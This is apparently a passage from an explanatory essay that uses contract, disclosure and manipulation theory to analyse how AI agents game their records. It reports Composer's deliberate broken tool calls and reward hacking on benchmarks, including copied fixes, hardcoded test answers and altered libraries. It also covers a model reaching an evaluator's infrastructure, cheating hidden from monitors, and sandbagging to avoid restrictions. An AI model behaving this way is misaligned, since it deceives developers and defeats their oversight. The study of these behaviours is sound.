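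This result needs a contract in which the value of a good report depends on the final outcome. If the principal paid separate bonuses for the report and the outcome, a shirker would gain as much from changing a report as a worker would. The cost of manipulation must also be high enough to deter shirkers. If it fell well below 0.42 in the example and shirkers changed their reports too, the report would always be good, and the principal would do best to return to paying 2.0 for the outcome alone. Povel and Strobl assume that the firm can set this cost at any level for free, which few developers can do.

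The damage from manipulation must also be small. If manipulation turns one in ten of the good outcomes it affects into bad ones, expected pay is 1.85, a saving of 0.15, but the principal loses a good outcome on 2 percent of tasks. The saving outweighs the loss only if the difference in value between a good outcome and a bad one is less than about 7.7. Povel and Strobl similarly find that tolerating manipulation suits firms where effort is only moderately productive. Where effort is highly productive, the firm wants managers to work even when they find it burdensome, so more of them would work and then manipulate.

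Povel and Strobl show that the result holds under several changes to the model, including when the manager must decide whether to manipulate before seeing the preliminary report and when the report depends on effort directly instead of only through the outcome. They suggest that firms already use contracts of this kind, such as bonuses that the firm can reclaim if later results are poor. But the model's central prediction, that harder-working managers manipulate more, is difficult to test because researchers can't observe effort. If a firm's share price falls when manipulation is discovered, that doesn't refute the model. The discovery reveals that the original report was bad, which can lower investors' expectations even if the firm was right to allow manipulation.

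A coding agent could be in a similar position if it has fixed a bug and knows the one failing test is unreliable. Letting it override that test could make the record more accurate, provided its reward also depends on whether the patch keeps working. If its reward depends only on the test results, an agent that hasn't fixed the bug gains just as much from the override, and the argument for tolerating overrides fails.

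### Telling the agent about its task

A developer can also give the agent better information. For example, full documentation of a codebase would show a coding agent how to fix bugs, but also how the tests work. Göx and Michaeli study when this kind of information is worth providing. Their information system reveals a condition that affects the agent's productivity in both real work and manipulation, so their result is about what the agent knows about its task, not how well the principal observes the outcome.

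An agent that knows the condition can work harder when work is productive, which benefits the principal, but it can also manipulate more when manipulation is productive. Göx and Michaeli prove that the principal should reveal either everything or nothing about the condition, depending mainly on whether work or manipulation responds more strongly to it.

For example, suppose that a unit of effort or manipulation always adds 1 to the record if the condition doesn't affect it, and adds 1 or 3 with equal probability if the condition does. Suppose also that manipulation does no direct damage, there is no noise, and the principal chooses the best b for each case.

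| What the condition affects | Surplus if the agent is uninformed | Surplus if the agent is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation only | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| Both equally | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Real work only | 1.6 | 2.08 |

Informing the agent is harmful only in the first row. In this example, it becomes worthwhile once the favourable condition raises the productivity of real work from 1 to about 1.9, even though the same condition raises the productivity of manipulation to 3. It can therefore be worth informing the agent even when the information helps manipulation more than it helps real work, as long as the difference isn't too large.

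How much to tell the agent also depends on b, the strength of its incentives. Suppose b is fixed in advance and the condition affects manipulation twice as strongly as work. Then full information is best when b is at most 0.4, and no information is best when b is higher. A developer that rewards test results strongly therefore has more reason to withhold details that would help the agent manipulate them.

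Göx and Michaeli find that the principal should always inform the agent fully if each unit of manipulation destroys a full unit of value. In their model, such a principal offers incentives only if the condition affects work more strongly than manipulation, because otherwise the damage from manipulation would exceed the benefit. So whenever the principal offers incentives, information helps work more than it helps manipulation. A developer that rewards its agent when the damage exceeds the benefit can't rely on this result, and giving the agent more information could increase the developer's losses.

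## How AI agents have gamed their records in practice

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its own coding model, Composer, partly on its users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* what the company gained from this and two ways the model gamed the record. Other developers and evaluators have measured how often AI agents inflate their test scores and how far the scores fall under a better measure.

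### Training a model on its users' responses

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, mostly on simulated tasks. A simulation can closely reproduce a programmer's computer, but not the programmer who judges the work, so Cursor also trains the model on real sessions. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs its own tests on the new version and releases it if the results are good and nothing has become significantly worse.

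A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The short cycle also means that the data come from the version Cursor is updating, or one very close to it. With older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of sessions.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3 percent.

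Developers rarely publish a measure of outcome monitoring's value as direct as Cursor's. It accounts for the agent's response to monitoring, because Cursor tested the model after it had trained on the new record. But it doesn't deduct the cost of the monitoring, or show what Cursor could have gained by putting the same effort into more simulated tasks. The survival rate of edits can also be gamed. A model can raise it by avoiding risky edits, without writing better code, and Composer did learn to avoid them at one point.

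### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

To read a file or run a command, Composer makes a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, so that it never received a negative reward on those tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as negative examples.

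Part of the reward for Cursor's Composer model also depended on the edits it made, so code it didn't write could not count against it. Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so the company couldn't treat every question as a failure. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

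Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't done. Their reactions make cheating easier to catch only if they are recorded. Cursor discarded sessions with broken tool calls, along with any evidence in them that users were unhappy.

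Developers also need to supervise simulated training. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), a later version of Composer began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments or to use the terminal as its only tool. Cursor watched for such habits during training and added rewards to discourage them.

### Why it pays to drop likely failures

A simple model shows how much a gap in the record can distort it. Suppose that the agent's probability of success on a task, p, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and that the agent can judge p before it starts. A success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns −1, and an unrecorded attempt earns 0. An honest attempt then earns

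p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average. This is negative when p is below one half, so the agent drops every such task. Its success rate on the remaining tasks is 75 percent, although it would be 50 percent if the agent attempted everything.

The agent also succeeds on only 37.5 percent of all tasks, because it attempts only half of them. An agent that attempted every task and succeeded on 60 percent would have a worse record but complete more tasks.

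Penalising unrecorded attempts reduces the problem. If an unrecorded attempt earns u, the agent drops a task when p is below (1 + u)/2.

| Reward for an unrecorded attempt | Tasks attempted | Recorded success rate | Successes as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| −0.5 | 75% | 62.5% | 46.9% |
| −1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Training leads to the same behaviour. Each recorded failure makes the agent less likely to attempt similar tasks honestly, and if the developer discards broken calls, no update discourages them.

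Dropping tasks isn't always bad for the developer. If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, and declining a task does no harm, the developer gains 0.25 per task from an agent that declines the hard ones and nothing from an agent that attempts every task. A reward of 0 is right for an honest refusal of this kind but too high for a broken tool call, which wastes the user's time and hides that the agent gave up.

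Other training methods can create the same incentive. Some researchers discard answers that exceed the maximum length, so a model can escape a penalty by running out of space. Cursor's technical report mentions one group that tried this and found answers grew longer too quickly. In small-scale tests, Cursor saw no benefit from discarding overlong answers, and it keeps them in its data.

Rewarding each edit relative to the average recorded edit could make an agent edit less and less, as Composer did, though Jackson and colleagues don't describe the quirk responsible in Composer's case. With the same probabilities, the average edit at first succeeds half the time, so the agent stops making edits with a below-average chance of success. The average then rises to 75 percent, so the agent also stops making edits with a chance between 50 and 75 percent. The editing rate halves with each round, to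 50 percent, 25 percent, 12.5 percent and so on, until the agent asks a question every time.

### When silence counts against the agent

Disclosure theory, a branch of economics, studies people who can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. In the standard example, a seller knows the quality of a product and can either prove it to buyers or say nothing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, showed that sellers end up revealing almost everything. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is of average quality, every seller with a better product gains by proving it. The average quality among silent sellers then falls, so the best of them gain by proving their quality too, and this continues until only sellers of the worst products have nothing to gain. Buyers are therefore right to treat silence as a sign of the worst quality.

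Cursor's treatment of broken tool calls follows the same logic. Once a missing result counts as a failure, the agent can't gain by hiding a failure. A seller already knows the product's quality, while Composer had to guess beforehand whether it would fail. But an attempt with any chance of success is still better for the agent than a certain penalty.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that some sellers can continue to hide bad news if others are silent for innocent reasons. Suppose that an agent's results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a fraction q of the records go missing by accident, for example because a machine crashes. The developer can't tell these from results that the agent has withheld, so it values every missing record at the average of all of them. The agent withholds any result below a threshold t, which has to equal that average:

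t = [q/2 + (1 − q)t²/2] / [q + (1 − q)t]

The solution is t = √q/(1 + √q), and the total share of missing records is √q. If accidents destroy 1 percent of the records, the agent withholds the worst 9 percent of the rest, so 10 percent are missing in total. If accidents destroy 4 percent, 20 percent are missing in total. A logging system that reduces accidental losses from 4 to 1 percent recovers 10 percent of all records, more than three times the 3 percent it saves from accidents.

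A developer that can commit to a rule can do better by scoring every missing record as the worst possible result, even though it knows that some go missing by accident. The agent then has no reason to withhold anything. In training, this rule adds a little noise to the rewards. It does more harm when a lost record would block the release of a good model.

It doesn't work for clarifying questions, because a question isn't always a way of hiding a failure. Suppose a successful edit is worth 1 to the user, a failed edit −1, and a question −0.4. The right reward for a question is then −0.4, and the agent asks whenever its chance of a successful edit is below 30 percent. But the value of a question depends on how ambiguous the request is, which the developer seldom knows.

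Disclosure theory also assumes that the results an agent chooses to show are genuine. Treating unreported results as failures can increase manipulation, because an agent that can no longer hide a bad result by withholding it has more reason to falsify it.

### How often agents game their tests

Published rates of reward hacking range from zero to more than three-quarters of runs. Much of the variation comes from the tests, which differ in how hard the task is to do honestly and how easily the agent can find a shortcut.

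In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as finding particular records in a large log. Each task had an honest solution and shortcuts of a kind that ordinary test setups leave open, such as a file of precomputed answers next to the input data. Exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares DeepSeek-R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but relied much less on reinforcement learning afterwards, had a rate of 0.6 percent. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

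Thaman also made the honest work harder without changing the shortcuts. The median number of tool calls in successful honest runs rose from 12 to 23, and the exploit rate rose for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose to 1.8 percent, a change too small to be reliable by itself. In the bonus model in the previous section, too, an agent has more reason to fake a pass when honest work takes more effort and faking doesn't. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on hard ones.

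Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time when one test had a wrong expected value and 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong expected value, it passed only 2.9 percent of the time.

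These figures show what a model does when it can pass only by cheating, a situation that is much rarer in ordinary work but does arise by accident. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a test that the institute misconfigured so that no model could solve it. The model under test tried to reach the institute's own infrastructure by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert.

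AISI found that every model it examined in its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the scope of the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates ranging from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. These rates are for attempts, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep successful ones out of its published scores.

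Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) report a much higher rate in *BAITBENCH*, where language models acting as judges classified 57.1 percent of runs as reward hacking. The researchers asked seven agents to build prediction models from tables of data and maximise a public test score. In two of the three tasks, the public test overlapped with the training data, so an agent could look up part of each answer instead of predicting it. In the third, the answers were random, so there was nothing to learn. A held-out test without the overlap showed which improvements were real. On the task scored by accuracy, the runs classified as reward hacking typically scored 25 percentage points lower on the held-out test than on the public one, compared with half a point for the other runs.

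When the prompt in *BAITBENCH* explicitly warned against exploiting shortcuts in the data, the rate fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent, and the agents that still used them were clearly going against their instructions. In the half of the runs with no instruction about valid methods, the agents arguably did just what the researchers asked, because exploiting a pattern in the data to raise a score is ordinary statistical modelling.

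How well instructions work depends on the model and the task. GPT-5.4's rate in *BAITBENCH* fell from 62 to 38 percent with the warning, while four of the other models showed no significant change. In *ImpossibleBench*, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating on contradictory short problems from 92 to 1 percent, but a similar change reduced it only from 66 to 54 percent on the larger software tasks.

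Zhong and colleagues had more success with GPT-5 on those larger tasks when they let it stop and flag a task for human attention, which reduced its cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Composer's broken tool calls also let it avoid hard tasks, but they left no trace in the training data. With a flag, the developer can see that the agent has stopped and that the task may be faulty.

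The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. AISI found no clear trend and attributed the differences largely to how each developer trains its models. That explanation fits the large difference between the two DeepSeek models.

### How far gaming inflates scores

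The error in an agent's score can be smaller than its rate of gaming, because the agent may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved anyway. The benchmark SWE-bench Pro makes it possible to compare the error with the rate of gaming. It consists of real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so an agent with access to the internet or the project's history can sometimes look up the answer.

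Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63 percent of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix.

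Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a similar proportion in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. A leading model had copied the reference solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked its access to GitHub, the site that hosts the code, the model still solved 237 of those tasks but failed the other third or so.

The inflation also differs between models. The table gives Jain's results for a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, with each model at its highest listed setting.

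| Model | Score with open access | Score with restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer 2.5 ranks third with open access and last with restricted access. A customer choosing between it and Claude Opus 4.6 on the open-access scores would pick the model that solves fewer of these bugs independently. Opus 4.8 scores 15 points higher than Opus 4.6 with open access, but only 6 points higher with restricted access. Part of each model's drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. Jain notes that looking things up is normal in real work, so an evaluator has to decide whether the score should include it.

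A leak can also mislead a developer during training. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run in which the company's model raised its SWE-Bench Pro score by 20 percent over a weekend, to about 64 percent, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. The developers became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks hadn't also risen. They found that it was taking solutions from project histories left in the test environment.

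The treatment of suspect results can matter more than any other choice in an evaluation. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff use language models, keyword searches and their own reading to flag possible reward hacks, and several human reviewers then decide how to score the flagged runs. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

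| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the suspect runs resembles Cursor's mistake with broken tool calls. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it would otherwise fail, discarding those runs removes failures from the record. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks most informative about a strong model. Counting every cheat as a failure has the opposite bias, because the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and its tasks are unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours in any case.

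### What hidden tests and human review reveal

Hidden tests can show whether a program does more than pass the tests its author could see. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 systems, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely. In runs with Claude Code, for instance, hidden scores were typically 43 to 48 points lower than visible ones. The gap also grew with program size, and its 90th percentile across runs rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase.

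The most extreme case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. One agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever program had the higher visible score, so it kept the table and discarded the real compiler.

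Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features failed when combined. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues define the gap between the two scores as reward hacking, but that gap also includes ordinary failures on harder tests. The genuine compiler had a 10-point gap without cheating. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if they were less able to make the parts work together.

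When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for the database task but rose by 25 points for the compiler. The new tests helped where the agent could combine features but had no incentive to.

Human reviewers can judge qualities that automated tests don't cover. When maintainers reviewed AI-written patches in a METR study, agents' adjusted success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than under the automated tests. The tests rarely rejected valid fixes. When maintainers reviewed rejected patches for 27 problems, they found a valid fix for only one.

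Other tests do penalise correct work. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, many of them because the tests required something that the instructions didn't mention. They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking leaks and clarifying tasks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Without internet access, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the 642 tasks in the repaired set, so gaming in earlier tests doesn't mean that current agents can't solve the tasks.

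Making the test environment more secure can remove most known exploits with little effect on performance. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading code and verified intermediate steps. The exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate, measured by hidden checks in both cases, stayed at about 83 percent. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also reduced honest performance on the original tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests preserved that performance, but agents could still write code that recognised particular tests.

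### Gaming that nobody caught

All of these rates depend on what the researchers could detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) measures cheating by planting shortcuts in 89 computer tasks and recording whether agents use them, so an agent that uses only other shortcuts counts as honest.

Even a careful audit can miss many cases. Thaman checked 50 runs that the automatic detector hadn't flagged and found no exploits. With a sample of that size, the true share of unflagged runs containing exploits could still be almost 6 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, nearly as high as the 6.5 percent rate the detector found before the environment became more secure.

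Detectors also miss more cheating on complicated work. In *ImpossibleBench*, where an agent can pass only by cheating, language models caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short programming problems but only 42 to 65 percent on larger software tasks. If a detector that catches 42 to 65 percent of cheating flagged 10 percent of runs, with no false positives, the true rate of cheating would be between 15 and 24 percent.

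Developers can't reliably detect cheating by asking the model. AISI found that models didn't consistently acknowledge their cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often showed no sign of it either. The Decoder reports that the reasoning showed no sign of cheating in 40 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning at all in 87 percent of its cases. In Thaman's tests, 72 percent of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification, so a monitor that relied on stated reasons would have missed the rest.

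Combining methods for detecting gaming helps, but the best combination depends on the purpose. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares hidden tests, language-model judges and checks for edited test files on programming problems, and finds that some methods are better for correcting scores and others for finding every case. For example, a hidden test detects a wrong answer but not a correct one that the agent copied.

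Preventing one form of gaming can also lead agents to another. After Dan and colleagues blocked internet access, some agents that could no longer download a fix altered the software libraries that the tests relied on. These changes didn't appear in the submitted code. The researchers then applied each agent's patch to a clean copy of the project and ran the tests there, so that altered libraries and testing tools no longer affected the result.

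A falling rate of detected gaming could therefore mean that training has made a model more honest or that the model has learned to avoid detection. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer of these problems. It also said that an outside evaluator can't determine which explanation is correct with tests before release, because this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

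## When the record decides what the agent may do next

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published policies that require stronger safeguards before deploying a model whose measured capabilities reach certain levels. If an agent has the goal of being deployed, a low capability score may therefore serve that goal better than a high one.

Bergemann and colleagues collect evidence that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when their record decides what they may do next. In experiments by Meinke and colleagues (2024), models deliberately scored lower after learning that a high score would trigger restrictions or unlearning, which is training to remove a capability. Van der Weij and colleagues (2025) found that models can underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on general benchmarks. Good general scores therefore don't show that a model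 tried its best on the dangerous-capability tests.

### Scoring low to win deployment

The economist Guoqiang Tian works through a simple case in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*. An agent with ability q chooses a performance level a, which can be anything from 0 up to q. Holding back costs the agent (q − a)²/2. The developer's evaluation measures performance perfectly, but the developer uses the score with probability ω. When it does, each extra unit of score lowers the chance of deployment by ν. The agent values future deployment at B and multiplies that value by a discount factor δ because deployment comes later. Its payoff is

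−(q − a)²/2 + δB(d₀ − ωνa)

where d₀ is the chance of deployment if the developer doesn't use the score. One more unit of performance saves the agent q − a in the cost of holding back and loses it δBων in expected deployment, so it chooses

a = q − δBων

or zero if this is negative. With δ = 0.9, B = 2, ν = 0.3 and an ability of 1, performance is 1 if the developer never uses the score, 0.73 if it uses the score half the time and 0.46 if it always does.

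The evaluation is the same in all three cases. Tian distinguishes monitoring capacity (how informative the evaluation is) from information use (how much of the result the developer uses in later decisions). By the free-disposal argument, more capacity can't hurt a developer that can commit to discarding information it doesn't want. Using more of the result can hurt the developer, however, because it changes the behaviour that the evaluation measures.

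Performance can fall without the developer losing information. A developer that knows δ, B, ω and ν can add 0.54 to a score of 0.46 to recover the true ability of 1. If the developer then bases deployment on the corrected score, the agent still holds back by 0.54, because each unit of score still lowers its chance of deployment by 0.3. The agent then has the same chance of deployment as an honest agent whose score isn't corrected, but it also bears the direct loss from holding back.

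The correction fails for agents that score zero, because the developer can't tell them apart. When the developer always uses the score, every agent with an ability below 0.54 scores zero. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 16 percent of the original variance remains after the developer sees the scores. If B is 3 instead of 2, agents hold back by up to 0.81 and 53 percent of the variance remains. The developer then learns most by committing to use the score only 78 percent of the time. It learns nothing in the other 22 percent of cases, but fewer agents score zero, and on average 42 percent of the variance remains.

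### When agents game by different amounts

To correct an agent's score, the developer has to know how much that agent games it. Suppose half of all models value deployment at 1 and half at 3. With the other numbers as before and the score always in use, models in the first group lower their scores by 0.27 and those in the second by 0.81. A score of 0.4 could then come from a model with an ability of 0.67 or 1.21. The developer knows the average amount of sandbagging, but adding it to every score gives the wrong ability for every model.

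*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this problem in general. Its agents differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and in how easily they can game the record. A high record can therefore come from either a high natural action or a high gaming ability. As the stakes rise, the record becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action. So a developer can raise the stakes to learn more about how readily a model games its tests, or lower them to learn more about its underlying ability.

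### Why it pays to underuse the data

Frankel and Kartik (2019) conclude in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that a decision should depend on such a record less strongly than the data themselves would justify. The derivation is easiest to follow for agents that inflate their scores to gain permissions, but it works the same way for agents that lower their scores.

Let q be the score that an agent would get without gaming, and suppose q has a variance of 1 across agents. The developer sees a record x and grants a level of permission y = c + bx. It wants y to equal q and loses the square of the difference. As in the linear model of manipulation, an agent with gameability k adds kb to its record, so x = q + kb. Here k differs between agents, with variance v, and is unrelated to q. The developer's error is

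y − q = c − (1 − b)q + b²k

If the developer sets c so that the average error is zero, the average squared error is

L(b) = (1 − b)² + v b⁴

The first term falls as the developer responds more strongly to the record. The second is the noise from unequal gaming, and it rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best b:

1 − b = 2v b³

Now suppose that the developer can't commit. It takes the agents' gaming as given and uses the best statistical prediction of q from x, which has a slope of 1/(1 + v b²). The rule is stable only when its slope equals the one the data justify:

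1 − b = v b³

The right-hand side is half as large as before. This developer accounts for the noise already in the record but not for the extra gaming that a stronger response would cause.

When v is 1, the stable slope is 0.68 and the average squared error is 0.318. The best slope is 0.59, with an error of 0.289. But once agents have responded to a slope of 0.59, the slope that best fits the data is 0.74, and switching to it would cut the error to 0.258. If agents expect the switch, they game more, and a developer that keeps updating its rule ends up back at 0.68. Even if it subtracts the average amount of gaming, a developer that takes scores at face value (b = 1) has an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the scores.

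A small reduction in b helps because, at a slope of 0.68, the developer is already making the best use of its data. With a slightly lower slope, it uses the data almost as well, while gaming noise falls in proportion to the reduction.

The monitor in this example has no measurement error, so a more precise one wouldn't help. Making agents more alike in their gameability would help a lot, because halving the standard deviation of k cuts the error under the best rule from 0.289 to 0.141. If every agent has the same k, the developer can subtract the gaming and the error disappears.

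*Muddled Information* also points out that showing an agent's actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. Suppose a large customer starts to base decisions on the developer's test score, and agents care equally about the customer's decisions and the developer's. Without commitment, the customer and the developer now each set a slope of 0.5, agents game the score in response to the combined slope of 1, and the developer's error rises from 0.318 to 0.5.

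Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules and a developer that cares only about accuracy. In the example, commitment reduces the error by only about 9 percent, but the reduction can be much larger when agents with low natural scores are the best at gaming. The advice reverses if the developer mainly wants to match its decision to agents' gaming ability, because a stronger response makes that ability easier to see.

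### Combining several records into one score

A developer that has promised to underuse its data will be tempted to break the promise once the results arrive. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies a partial remedy, in which an intermediary sees several records and passes on a single score. The decision-maker can respond to the score as it likes, but it can't reweight records it never sees. In a company, the intermediary could be an evaluation team that reports one number to the people who decide on release.

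In Ball's main example, two records measure the same quality, which has a variance of 1. Each record's error is independent and also has a variance of 1. Agents differ in how easily they can game each record, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Solving the model under three degrees of commitment gives the following weights.

| What the developer can commit to | Weight on first record | Weight on second record | Average squared error |
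|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.3770 |
| A single score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.3765 |
| The decision itself | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.3747 |

The single score gives the second record less weight than a decision-maker who saw both records would want, which discourages gaming where gaming does the most damage. It gives the first record more weight to compensate, so the score is right on average, and someone who sees only the score can do no better than follow it.

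Without any gaming the error here would be 0.333, so even full commitment recovers only about 5 percent of the loss from gaming. Ball proves that a single score almost always helps to some extent when there are several records, but it can't help when there is only one, since any linear score then reveals the record. Some evidence suggests that allowing for gaming improves results in practice. Björkegren and colleagues (2023) estimated a model close to Ball's in a field experiment, and the decision rule derived from it outperformed one trained without regard to manipulation.

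### Ability that an agent can hide but not fake

In Ball's model, an agent's ability to game the measure is unrelated to its quality. But an AI agent's ability and alignment may well be related, and the value of an evaluation then depends on whether more capable agents tend to be better or worse aligned. Bergemann and colleagues analyse this, assuming that an agent can conceal capabilities, for example by failing a hard test on purpose, but can't fake ones it lacks.

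In the model, the right action depends on a state of the world θ, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Only the agent sees θ. The developer wants the action to equal θ, and its loss is the squared difference between the two. The agent wants the action to equal θ + β, where β is its bias. An agent with capability c can take actions only up to c. The developer can't reward the agent for matching the state, but it can cap the agent's actions, for example with a spending limit, and base the cap on the evaluation.

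If the developer knows β, and β is at most one half, the best cap is the lower of 1 − β and the agent's capability. A higher cap lets the agent respond properly when θ is high but also lets it overshoot when θ is lower, and these effects balance at 1 − β.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be weak, with a capability of 0.8, or capable, with a capability of 1. One type has a bias of 0.1 and the other 0.4. Without an evaluation, the best single cap is 0.71 whichever type is more biased.

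If the capable agent has the smaller bias, the developer wants to cap it at 0.9 and the weak agent at 0.6. The capable agent has no reason to fail the test on purpose, because a low score brings a tighter cap. The weak agent would like the looser cap but can't pass the test. If the capable agent has the larger bias, the developer wants to cap it at 0.6 and let the weak agent use its full capability of 0.8. The capable agent would then fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap. To prevent this, the developer must not give a low score a looser cap than a high one, and its best option is to cap both agents at 0.71.

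| Average loss | Capable agent less biased | Capable agent more biased |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | 0.0468 | 0.0468 |
| Evaluation | 0.0417 | 0.0468 |
| Full knowledge of the agent | 0.0417 | 0.0423 |

Bergemann and colleagues prove the same pattern for a continuous range of capabilities. An evaluation does as well as full knowledge when bias falls as capability rises, but asking agents to reveal their type has no value when bias rises with capability. If bias first rises and then falls, the best policy is to set the same cap for all agents of intermediate capability and relax it for agents that prove themselves very capable.

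The second case is a problem for policies that restrict models more tightly as their measured capabilities grow. These policies make the most sense if more capable models are more dangerous, but a capable model then also has the most to gain from appearing weak. Restrictions that don't depend on the score avoid this incentive, but they also hold back harmless models. However, a safeguard that protects the public without limiting the model's pursuit of its own goals wouldn't give it a reason to underperform on purpose.

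Both parts of the assumption about imitation are questionable. Developers may be able to uncover hidden ability, for example by adding a little noise to a model's weights, a technique Bergemann and colleagues mention. They also cite work in which models avoided the behaviour that reinforcement learning would have strengthened, and so resisted attempts to bring out an ability.

Agents can also counterfeit a pass. Coding agents have passed benchmarks by looking up the answers, including answers to problems they couldn't otherwise solve. If the weak, biased agent in the example could pass by cheating, it would get a cap of 0.9, and the average loss would rise to 0.0483, leaving the developer worse off than with no evaluation.

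### Better alignment and less uncertainty

In a second model, Bergemann and colleagues study the value of making an agent less biased on average and the value of being less uncertain about its bias. The payoffs are the same as in the first model, but every agent can now take any action. Training produces an agent whose bias has mean μ and variance σ². They call a lower μ better mean alignment and a lower σ² better interpretability.

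If the developer imposes no cap, an agent with bias β always overshoots by β, so the average loss is μ² + σ². Reducing σ² is then worth the same whatever the mean. If the developer can impose a cap, and no possible bias is too large, the best policy is a single cap for every agent:

cap = 1 − √(μ² + σ²)

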